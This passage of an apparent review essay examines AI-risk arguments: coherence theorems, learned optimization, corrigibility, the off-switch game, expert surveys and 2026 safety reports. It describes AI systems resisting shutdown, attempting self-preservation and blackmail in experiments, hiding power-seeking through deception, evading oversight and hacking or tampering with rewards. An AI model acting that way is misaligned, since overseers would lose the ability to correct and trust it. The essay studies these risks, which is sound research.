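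Shah applied the same point to the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. A utility function over histories could be wrong only about whether he needlessly stubs his toe one afternoon, and maximizing it would do little harm. The claim is plausible for errors about broad features of the world that people care about, such as whether their experiences correspond to reality. But an agent that chooses actions for their effect on such features already has goals, and the coherence argument was supposed to establish that it would have them.

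Shah objected only to the inference from intelligence to goals. He treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate argument that requires evidence about people. He also expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because anything a designer can write down must be fairly simple. His objection therefore does not apply to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, since Bostrom stipulated an explicit top goal. It is a stronger objection to Omohundro's claim about systems of any design. Omohundro had defined an AI as something with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so his argument begins with goal-directed systems and cannot show that other systems will become goal-directed.

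### Avoiding exploitation without a utility function

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited theorems as showing that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or risk choosing a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none establishes this.

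The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve exploitation, and neither does the version by the statistician Leonard Savage, which constructs the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. In a 2007 paper, Omohundro set out to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness and continuity, and the economics paper he simplified had assumed every axiom except independence.

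The weak point in these arguments is the assumption that the system's preferences are complete. Suppose an AI system advises a museum and has no preference between restoring a painting and spending $10,000 on school visits. If it were exactly indifferent, adding $100 to the school visits would make it prefer them. If it still has no preference after the addition, it has a *preferential gap*, and its preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the two original options equal utility, and any increase in the utility of one would then make the system prefer it.

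A trader could try to exploit the gap. The system starts with $10,000 for school visits, swaps it for the restoration, and then swaps the restoration for $9,900 of school visits. It doesn't consider either swap a change for the worse, yet it ends up $100 short. But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps, and Thornley offered a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the system from choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the system refuses the second swap and keeps the restoration.

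Thornley also proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving it with C, which is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, so every option ahead was worse than A, and an agent that reasoned backwards would not have turned down A.

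The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Three of the arguments assume the fourth axiom, completeness, so they don't work without it. His argument for completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, which excludes a rule about options already declined. That assumption may be right about rational agents, but the argument predicts how advanced AI systems will behave only if they ignore the options they have declined, and it is hard to see why they would.

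Some commenters on Thornley's post objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify, which affects his title more than his argument. Another pointed out that an observer who watches the museum system choose the restoration and then refuse $9,900 of school visits could describe it as having complete preferences. Thornley replied that such descriptions yield no predictions until someone specifies what the preferences are about, as Shah also argued. A third objection was that the rule requires memory and works only if the other party accepts a refusal, which a wolf trying to eat a sheep does not.

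One commenter challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously foolish. Another suggested three: a system for which a full ranking would take too much computation, one that copies the gaps in human values, and one that falls back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. All three seem feasible, and a cautious developer might want the last.

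Thornley's rule is a counterexample to the universal claim, but it offers less reassurance about danger. A system that cannot rank paperclips against staples, but always wants more of each, still has a reason to take the hospital's steel. Incomplete preferences reduce the danger only if the missing preferences are ones that would lead to harmful behavior. Thornley later proposed creating such a gap deliberately, by training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to use resources to delay it.

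In a December 2023 working paper, another philosopher, Adam Bales, examined the argument that sophisticated systems will maximize expected utility because they act competently and exploitable agents would act less competently. He concluded that the argument fails, but he thought its failure pointed towards more plausible ones. An agent can be exploitable and still perform well. The warehouse system loses money only if a trader makes the right offers in the right order, and otherwise its cyclic preferences cost it nothing. Removing every possible inconsistency also takes computation that the system could use for its work. Bales recommended using several models of advanced AI instead of one, and he thought that finding out what goals, if any, such a system is likely to develop sometimes matters more than formalizing how it decides.

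Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that coherence puts pressure on a system to become goal-directed, even if coherence arguments don't prove where the system ends up. A system that notices it has paid for a series of trades only to end up with what it started with has a reason to change. But only a system that already cares about the money has this reason, and the strength of the reason depends on how often the losses occur. The force of the argument therefore depends on a system's circumstances, which one could investigate by asking what the system loses through inconsistency and whether anything corrects that inconsistency.

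### Having a utility function and caring about the whole world

By 2026, critics were also pointing out that an agent can have a utility function without caring about the state of the whole world. The popular version of the argument doesn't distinguish the two. The agents in the classic scenarios have no rules about how they get their results, care about everything everywhere into the distant future, and can always use more resources, but the axioms don't require any of these traits.

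A trading program illustrates the difference. Suppose a reference trader maximizes profit and will break the law to do it. A second program's utility function awards 1 for copying the reference trader's next trade if that trade is legal, and 1 for making no trade if it is illegal. The second program is a perfectly consistent maximizer, and it makes most of the reference trader's profit without the illegal trades. The range of actions a program considers can also be limited. A chess program considers only legal moves, so it never tries to bribe or distract its opponent, and it still plays far better than any human.

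However, a limited set of actions does not guarantee limited effects. Evolved tic-tac-toe programs that could only submit moves once won games against each other by making the board so large that rival programs ran out of memory and crashed. A cap on memory would have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of adding it beforehand.

These examples make the dispute one about costs. Results are easier to grade than conduct. For example, a trading firm sees its profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. A developer could first train an unconstrained system and then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks a rule. That might roughly double the training cost, which a company could afford, but this approach doesn't help if the first system is already too dangerous to run. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues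 that developers don't need to build systems whose long-term goals would stay benign under extreme optimization. According to the essay, this is most reassuring for systems of intermediate capability, which might help researchers make later systems safe.

### Training that selects for outcomes

Developers train systems on results, and this gives defenders of the early threat model a better reply than the theorems do. If a training environment scores what a system achieves by the end of a task, strategies that keep undoing their own progress score badly and training removes them. Biological evolution did something similar, which would explain why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. On this account, defenders need two arguments, and coherence is relevant only to the second. The first has to show that advanced systems will care about outcomes, and the second that a competent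 system that cares about outcomes will seek resources and protect itself.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives some support to the idea that training on outcomes alone can select against restraint, even when no designer wants that. It studies agents that act for people in the real world, for example by making phone calls. Such an agent should keep to business hours, complete any required authentication, and stop calling somebody who doesn't answer. A reward based only on the outcome can't express these constraints, and breaking them often makes the agent look more successful. Li and Shi's remedy is to penalize violations along the way while still rewarding the outcome. This is also evidence that developers have a commercial reason to train restraint back in, since a phone agent that harasses customers is a bad product. It is less clear whether such penalties still work on systems that can hide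 what they do.

Competition may also select for outcome-pursuing agents after training. In a school stock-market game, most pupils might not care about the pretend money and instead try to make share prices form funny numbers. They would miss easy profits, which the few pupils who do want the money would take, and those few pupils' trades would soon set the prices. The example supports both sides, because the market would end up looking as if everyone cared about money even though nothing made the first group care. It applies to AI to the extent that systems compete for resources they need to keep operating and nobody stops the winners.

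### Learned goals and the role of reward

Shah noted in his slides that the explicit utility maximizer had no development model, meaning an explanation of how such a system would come to exist. "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described a possible route. Training is an optimization process that searches through possible networks for one that performs well. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, searching through possible actions for those that best serve its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues called the training objective the *base objective* and the network's own objective the *mesa-objective*.

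The two objectives can differ. Suppose developers train a network to find its way out of mazes, and every exit in training has a green sign above it. A network that plans routes to exits and one that plans routes to green signs earn the same score. If developers then move the signs, the second network will plan skilful routes to the wrong place. It pursues a goal that nobody programmed into it, and does so by weighing plans against their results. Ordinary machine learning could therefore produce an agent that pursues outcomes without any programmer making the mistake Bostrom described. Hubinger and colleagues described this only as a possibility. Whether a given network does any internal search is an empirical question, and a large set of learned habits could earn the same score on many tasks.

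Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged a different assumption in his 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target". Many writers had reasoned that a system trained on reward would want reward, and would therefore seize control of whatever delivers it. Turner argued that reward is better understood as the thing that changes the network. In REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 whose relatives developers still use on language models, the change in the network's parameters θ after it takes action *a* in situation *s* is

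$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where π is the probability the network gave to the action, *r* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a cleaning robot drops its rubbish in a bin with probability 20% and wanders off with probability 80%. It happens to use the bin and earns a reward of 1. In the simplest version, with one adjustable score per action, a baseline of zero and α set to 1, this single update raises the probability of using the bin to about 55%. The reward acts as a multiplier on the size of the change. The robot doesn't need any concept of reward for this to happen, and if it has never tampered with its reward sensor, the update has never strengthened tampering.

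Turner's argument refutes the general inference that a system trained on reward wants reward. It also shows that a network optimized for reward by training has been confused with one that is optimal for reward. The best possible policy might well include seizing the sensor, but training doesn't usually find that policy. The argument has limits, though. Some reinforcement learners build a model of their environment and search for actions that they predict will earn reward, so for them reward, or an estimate of it, is close to a target. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, training and people who game both, so it could form the idea of pursuing reward without stumbling on it. And a robot that doesn't want reward might still want full bins badly enough to cause trouble. Turner and Hubinger both deny that the training signal simply becomes the system's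 goal.

The early writers had some excuse for treating reinforcement learners as reward maximizers. In his 2014 book, Bostrom was thinking of algorithms that learn to estimate how much reward each state or action will lead to. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s, such as the Go program AlphaGo, used such estimates to choose their moves, and many researchers expected advanced AI to work the same way. The developers of language models later relied mainly on methods closer to REINFORCE. The early writers' forecast about algorithms was reasonable, though it turned out wrong for the most prominent systems, but their inference about goals was too quick even then.

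A utility maximizer wouldn't necessarily tamper with its own scoring system either. An agent considering such a change can judge the result by the new scoring or the old. Setting every score to the maximum looks excellent by the new scoring but terrible by the old, because the agent would stop pursuing what it now values. Daniel Dewey made this argument before he joined Open Philanthropy, and Shah drew on it in 2018.

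### The claim that today's systems are only a stage

Many people concluded from the mild behaviour of early chatbots that the classic arguments were obsolete. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, replied that the arguments were only ever about generally intelligent systems that can steer the world on their own at least as well as humans do. A hand-coded opponent in a shooting game is also an AI system, but nobody treats its harmlessness as evidence about superintelligence. On this view, the models that companies release are by-products of their attempts to build a generally intelligent system, and a harmless model shows only that they haven't yet succeeded.

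Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He expects future AI to differ in kind from today's language models and, unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first, to pursue its goals ruthlessly, with "callous indifference" to whether people live or die. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) supports this kind of view with a thought experiment in which AI systems work in a closed box for the equivalent of centuries. For them to make progress comparable to that of human civilization, something in the box must keep sorting good ideas from bad ones. Over that time, the human text the systems first learned from would lose its influence, and whatever does the sorting would come to shape everything else. The essay concludes that the box either needs ruthless agents at the start or creates them along the way.

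The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that habits copied from human text will last indefinitely, but weaker reason to expect ruthlessness. The essay's standard of comparison is human civilization, which progressed mostly through people with loyalties, scruples and limited ambitions, working within institutions that tested their ideas. Selecting for true theories doesn't require selecting for theorists who want power. Ruling out a box that works this way requires arguing that artificial minds couldn't have stable scruples, or would lose them in competition with minds that had none.

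*Context-dependent consequentialism* considers an agent that pursues a goal in some respects and not in others, such as an AI scientist that picks whichever experiment will teach it most but doesn't hack the server to get more computing time. This mix of motives might disappear because training selects against it, or because the agent reflects on its motives and abandons the constraint. A comment on *Foom & Doom 2* discusses a version of the second idea, the "Internal Competition Argument", in which an agent with mixed motives gradually comes to care only about outcomes. Its goals for the future give it a reason to anticipate its constraints and remove them, while a constraint on its present actions gives it no reason to preserve that constraint. This is plausible when the agent experiences a constraint as an obstacle. But people also identify with some of their constraints, such as wanting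 to treat a partner well, and don't keep looking for ways around them. Nobody knows which kind of constraint training produces. The same comment questions whether Yudkowsky ever claimed that a superintelligence would care only about future outcomes, so part of this dispute may concern a position that few people hold.

Critics object that defenders can say "later systems will be different" after every harmless model, however capable, and so never update on anything. They add that this prediction has a poor record in machine learning, where the core of the leading reinforcement-learning algorithms has changed little in three decades. Defenders answer that reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly adjusts abilities that a model already has, so its mild effects are little evidence of what the methods that produce new abilities will do. They also point to recent systems that learn a model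 of their environment and use it to plan.

How much a harmless model should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Take three hypotheses with equal starting probability: dangerous drives appear gradually as systems improve, they appear only near the end, or they never appear. Suppose the chance of seeing harmless chatbots is 50% under the first hypothesis and 95% under each of the others. After seeing them, the probability of "gradually" falls from 33% to 21%, while "near the end" and "never" each rise to about 40%. The total probability of danger falls from 67% to 60%. Ruthenis is right that seeing harmless chatbots doesn't help us tell late danger from no danger. But anyone who gave some weight to gradual danger should still have become a little less worried, and someone who expected gradual danger can't switch to the late version afterwards and claim that nothing has changed.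 Bostrom, at least, described the late version before these chatbots existed. His 2014 book warned that a system might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once it was strong.

The claim becomes untestable if its supporters define general intelligence as the ability to act like a ruthless optimizer, because any system with scruples then fails to qualify. To make it testable, they would have to define general intelligence only by the tasks a system can complete, such as months-long research projects done without human help. They would also have to predict how such a system will behave if its developers have not trained it specifically to behave well. For example, they could predict that it will take resources nobody assigned to it, work around restrictions that get in its way, and pursue the same aims in different settings. A system that met the standard but did none of these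 things, even when it had the opportunity and believed nobody was watching, would then be evidence against the claim. Less capable systems can also provide evidence if supporters predict in advance that these behaviours become more common as training on long tasks increases. Experimenters have begun to measure coherence and goal pursuit in real models, so such predictions can be tested before any system meets the standard.

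### Which parts of the threat model hold, and when

The early threat model was a chain of claims, and the objections damage some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Standing | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that avoids exploitation must maximize expected utility | Fails as a theorem | Complete preferences, which exploitation arguments don't establish |
| Anything that maximizes a utility function is dangerous | Fails | The twitching robot and the law-abiding trader are both maximizers |
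| A system trained on reward will want reward | Fails as a general inference | Can hold for systems that plan using predicted reward, or that learn what reward is and come to value it |
| An agent with open-ended goals about the world gains from resources and survival | Holds conditionally | It can plan, more resources would help, and no constraint or stronger motive outweighs the gain |
| Training on outcomes produces such agents | Unsettled | How networks generalize, and whether developers also train for good conduct |
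| The most capable systems will lose whatever restraint they had | Unsettled | Whether constraints survive reflection and competition |

The failures in the first two rows existed from the beginning. Completeness was one of the published axioms, and in 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang had described a money pump for agents with incomplete preferences. A reader in 2008 could therefore have asked whether such agents could avoid the pump. Writers who presented the coherence argument as settled mathematics deserve a lower mark for it.

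The conditional claim in the fourth row doesn't depend on a coherence theorem. Bostrom made it in 2003 about a system with an explicit top goal. The paperclip factory scenario requires only a system that compares plans by their results, has a goal of making more clips than its allotted steel can yield, and has no other motive restraining it. The early writers lacked a good argument that capable AI would meet those conditions by default. MIRI's forecasts about superintelligent agents depended on such an argument, as did the urgency of its work on corrigibility, but much of its technical work, such as its papers on logical uncertainty, did not.

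## Surveys, field reviews and citations since 2018

Surveys and field reviews are better evidence of how much the field's threat model changed than the theoretical disputes are, because researchers can stop worrying about a danger without anyone refuting the argument for it. Citations and follow-up studies help establish whether anyone used the early research after that change.

### A 2020 survey of researchers

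Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported on a survey they had run in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

- *"Superintelligence"*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's 2014 book.
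- *Influence-seeking*: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and humanity loses control once they are capable enough. This is part 2 of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like".
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. This is part 1 of the same essay.
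- *War*: developments in AI make a war between humans far worse.
- *Misuse*: people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

The median answers for these five scenarios lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

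In the clearest sign of drift, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may still think it as likely as before in absolute terms. Suppose that in 2015 a researcher gave this scenario a 5% chance and all other AI catastrophes together another 5%, so that it made up half of the total risk. By 2020 she has read about other dangers and raised their total to 20%. She still gives the scenario a 5% chance, but it now makes up only a fifth of the total risk. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett mentioned this kind of explanation.

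The scenario also combines several claims. A respondent who came to expect slower progress, or many AI systems instead of one, would lower their estimate without changing their mind about goal-directed AI. The median respondent still gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems cause the catastrophe. Much of the drift may therefore reflect changed views about the speed of the catastrophe and the number of systems involved.

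OpenAI had released GPT-3 only about three months before the survey, so most respondents had probably changed their minds for other reasons. Critics had already attacked the original scenarios, and most of the alternatives had drawn attention only in the previous four years or so. The classic scenario was losing support before language models came to dominate the field. It's hard to say how much, because nobody had run the same survey earlier and the 69% figure depends on respondents' memories of what they used to believe.

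One commenter tried to turn the probabilities into research priorities and concluded that improving cooperation was about half as important as working on hard alignment problems. Another participant objected that research fields and risk scenarios don't match one to one. This objection also applies to judgments of the early research. A method for making AI systems accept shutdown could help in all three misalignment scenarios, so it could remain valuable even if researchers lost interest in the scenario that inspired it.

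### From delegates to language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind described a different change, in the type of system researchers had in mind. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) says that earlier work had mostly assumed a *delegate agent*, which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world. Kenton and colleagues studied *language agents*, which can act only by producing text. They suspected that other researchers had neglected these systems because text seemed to offer few ways to do serious harm. Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually have relatively limited potential to cause harm. Kenton and colleagues disagreed, because a language agent can deceive and manipulate people.

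They blamed such behaviour on designers' mistakes, as Bostrom had, but they considered many more kinds of mistake. Even without writing down a top goal, a designer might choose the wrong training data, set up the training process badly, or fail to specify what the system should do in unfamiliar conditions.

At least one early paper that was not about delegates carried over fairly directly to language models. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues studied an "Oracle AI", a system of at least human intelligence that runs on an isolated computer and only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Kenton and colleagues called this paper foundational for their own. They dropped the assumption of human-level intelligence, which let them study systems that already existed.

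Kenton and colleagues also noted that the line between the two types was fuzzy, because a developer could connect a language agent's output to physical machinery. Developers later did something similar by giving language models software tools. So the 2016 remark about speech systems looked wrong by 2021, but Amodei and colleagues' claim in the same passage that a trend toward greater autonomy could make accidents worse has held up better.

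In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that ideas such as corrigibility needed rethinking for the new models, but they also described ways the older worry could return. One was the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of past attempts at a task, each labelled with the reward it earned. A user can then ask the model for an attempt that earns a high reward, which brings back the problem of specification gaming. They also thought developers might train foundation models by self-play, as with AlphaGo, or on a huge range of reinforcement-learning tasks, and that this could encourage deception and strategic planning.

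### The threat model DeepMind's team agreed on

DeepMind's safety team reviewed the published threat models in 2022 and found considerable agreement. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, the team counted five that, like its own, combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralization with a misaligned system that seeks power.

The system in the team's threat model is very close to an explicit utility maximizer, since it scores possible plans by some metric and picks the best. The main difference is that training produces the metric, whereas programmers wrote the goal in Bostrom's example. The team suggested that such a system would probably arise during training on human feedback rather than text prediction, because the tasks in that later stage benefit more from planning.

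The agreement is less impressive because the team looked mainly at popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and considered only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, which excluded war and misuse. The team had also done little analysis of disasters caused by many systems interacting, and found no published threat model that combined such a disaster with goal misgeneralization. A later commenter on the post endorsed the team's scheme but doubted that language models would become goal-directed enough for the deception it described.

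### Risk categories in 2026

The broadest recent review is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which over 100 experts helped produce. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is one of the eight risks it covers. It is classed as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and takes up about eight of the roughly fifty pages on risks.

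In the 2020 survey, by contrast, misaligned AI accounted for half of the median respondent's probability. The difference doesn't show that concern had fallen, because the survey covered only existential catastrophes, while Bengio and colleagues also discuss scams and job losses. Page counts aren't comparable between editions either, because the 2026 edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Loss of control could therefore take up a larger share of the pages without anyone becoming more worried about it.

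It is more informative to compare the threat models part by part:

| Part | "Superintelligence" in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) | Loss of control in Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | A single AI system | A scaled-up foundation model tuned on human feedback | One or more general-purpose AI systems |
| Source of the bad goal | Not stated | Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization | The same two causes, or a person who directs the system to undermine control |
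| Route to harm | World domination | Power-seeking, hidden by deception | Evading oversight and resisting attempts to regain control |
| Speed | Quick | Not stated | Differs between scenarios |

Ideas about what type of system would pose a risk and where its goal would come from changed a great deal, but ideas about how it would cause harm changed much less. Early research on why an agent would resist shutdown dealt with how harm would occur, so it stayed more relevant than a comparison between paperclip maximizers and chatbots would suggest. Research that depended on a programmer writing the goal lost more of its relevance.

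Bengio and colleagues wrote that worries about losing control of AI go back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and that recent improvements in AI had revived these worries. In February 2026, before the July attack on Hugging Face, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By August, the section on control in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed among the possible early warnings attempted self-preservation and blackmail, which had been seen under specific experimental conditions. It also described reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, as a leading concern among people who build evaluations, because models find loopholes in the tests.

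In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published a counterpart to DeepMind's review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They drew eight properties that would contribute to loss of control from published threat models, including self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking. Three of the researchers then independently rated 19 experimental studies on whether each measured the property it claimed to, covered all of it, and would generalize to real use. Overall they called loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. The label is not an estimate of probability. No study scored well on generalizing to real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

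The reviews appear to conflict on situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible", whereas Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models now regularly recognize tests as tests. Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. A model can notice that a task looks artificial without knowing much about itself, and Uuk and colleagues were concerned about studies of self-knowledge in which a model might have memorized the answers. More generous scoring could also have reversed their rating.

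Uuk and colleagues defined power-seeking by instrumental convergence, citing a 2012 paper by Bostrom, and wrote that their findings do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments. Researchers are therefore still organizing work around an early idea in 2026. But Uuk and colleagues chose to study power-seeking because they thought it had the worst consequences, and they left out cases where people gradually hand over decisions to AI. Their choice shows that some researchers still seriously argue that power-seeking AI could cause harm, but it doesn't show how many consider this the most likely route to harm.

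### What later researchers took from early papers

Later researchers built on the results of some early papers and took little more than the name of a problem from others.

Bommasani and colleagues cited the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, for the concept of corrigibility, and cited Omohundro for why an agent would resist changes to its goal. The 2015 paper also analysed compensating an agent for the utility it would lose by being shut down. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 2 if someone presses its shutdown button, so it has a reason to prevent the press. If its designers add 8 to its utility whenever someone presses the button, it expects 10 either way and no longer has that reason. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button, so the technique is at best a partial solution.

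Later work has mostly tried new techniques on the same problem. Thornley, for example, plans to train agents that have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. In "Corrigibility as a Singular Target" (2025), Ram Potham and Max Harms propose that a foundation model's overriding goal should be to keep certain people able to guide and correct it. In the 2015 setting, the agent's task conflicted with its shutdown button. Potham and Harms want to remove that conflict by giving the model no separate task goal that could outweigh correction. They offered a research plan without experimental results, so their paper is evidence of renewed interest but not yet of progress.

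"The Off-Switch Game" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has had more direct successors. In this game a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for an action of uncertain value *U* and a person who always chooses correctly,

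$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],\,0)$$

The robot accepts the off switch because it is unsure what the person wants. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. The result also depends on the person's judgment. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q* in this example. If *q* is above 40%, acting immediately is worth more.

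Kenton and colleagues drew on the problem Hadfield-Menell's group had studied, citing them when they gave disabling an off switch as an example of a harmful incentive. "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, extends the group's model. It lets the robot know things the person doesn't, and shows that the robot may then avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares the person's aims. This is an advance on the 2016 result, and makes it less reassuring for systems that know much more than their supervisors.

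Hadfield-Menell's group published the broader framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in the same year. In it, a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows, and the robot learns about the reward from the person's actions. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, listed agents that stay uncertain about their reward among the important approaches, since uncertainty gives them a reason to consult people. For years researchers tried such *assistance games* only in simple settings. In "AssistanceZero" (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied them to a much harder problem, in which an assistant helps a person build structures in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals the person has. The assistant predicts the person's actions and the reward, and plans ahead with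 a method adapted from AlphaZero. In a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

In AssistanceZero, later researchers clearly used an early framework rather than just its vocabulary. The work does not show whether the framework can handle goals much harder to state than the shape of a building.

The main legacy of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is its list of problems. Bommasani and colleagues cited it when discussing unfamiliar data and the supervision of very capable models. Reward hacking, another problem on the list, is one of the eight properties in the review by Uuk and colleagues. That review found two studies of reward hacking with positive results, including evidence that models can progress from simple gaming to tampering with their own reward, and that standard remedies do not stop this. Ten years after the paper, researchers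 still recognize reward hacking as an unsolved problem. This supports the judgment of Amodei and colleagues about what to study, but it is little evidence for or against the experiments they proposed.

"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, has had a narrower influence. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical claims. For example, until someone can compute a very distant digit of π, a ticket that pays a dollar if that digit is 7 should sell for about 10 cents. Garrabrant's group required prices that no trader using an efficient strategy could exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount, and they gave an algorithm that produces such prices. "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, built on the theory by extending related ideas from beliefs to choices,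 but it is also theoretical, and Demski had worked at MIRI. None of the eight properties in the 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues concerns logical uncertainty. This bears on the relevance of "Logical Induction" to current concerns rather than its quality, which Open Philanthropy's reviewer had praised.

### Measuring late recognition with citation counts

Researchers who study citations call a paper that gains recognition only after a long quiet period a *sleeping beauty*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure of this, the beauty coefficient. Let *c<sub>t</sub>* be the number of citations a paper receives *t* years after publication, and let *t<sub>m</sub>* be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak. For each year, take the gap between the line and the actual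 count, divide it by the actual count or by 1, whichever is larger, and add up the results:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\dfrac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}$$

Suppose a paper's yearly counts are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 10. The line runs through 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the gaps are 0, 3, 5, 7 and 0. The actual count is 1 in each year with a gap, so dividing by it changes nothing and *B* = 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. A paper with counts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 lies exactly on the line and gets *B* = 0. Dividing by the actual count means that early citations lower the score. The coefficient is higher when a paper goes longer with few citations and when its peak is higher.

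Ke and colleagues applied the measure to more than 22 million papers. A physics paper from 1951 that attracted few citations until 1994 scored 1,722. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many of the highest-scoring papers became important in a discipline other than their own.

They also noticed that the top sleeping beauties in physics fell into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic had very similar citation histories. They suggested that a community may ignore a premature topic even when the people writing about it are already famous. Drift is a confound here, because when a topic comes back into fashion, good and mediocre papers on it can start gaining citations at the same time. A high coefficient for a paper on corrigibility would therefore not by itself show that the paper was good.

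Field growth alone can make a paper appear to awaken. Suppose a field publishes 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 papers in successive years, and 2% of each year's papers cite the same early paper. Its yearly counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which give a coefficient of about 3. Dividing each count by the number of papers published that year removes the effect. But growth also adds papers that could be cited instead. When Ke and colleagues reshuffled citations at random while preserving their order in time, yearly citations to the top sleeping beauties typically declined quickly. A paper cited by a steady share of a growing field is therefore doing better than a randomly chosen one.

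Raw totals have other problems. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, so a total partly reflects an early start. Authors also cite work to disagree with it, as Kenton and colleagues did with the remark about speech systems in "Concrete Problems". And some influence leaves no citation, because a researcher can write about reward hacking without crediting anyone. The gaps are especially large in this field, where most discussions of risk scenarios had appeared only as blog posts, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett complained.

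A fairer method would be to take a random sample of later works that cite an early paper and check what each took from it. "AssistanceZero" would count as a use of the assistance-game framework, because its method depends on it. A paper that mentions "Corrigibility" once in its introduction would count only as a mention. The check could also include blog posts and papers that use an idea without citing its source.

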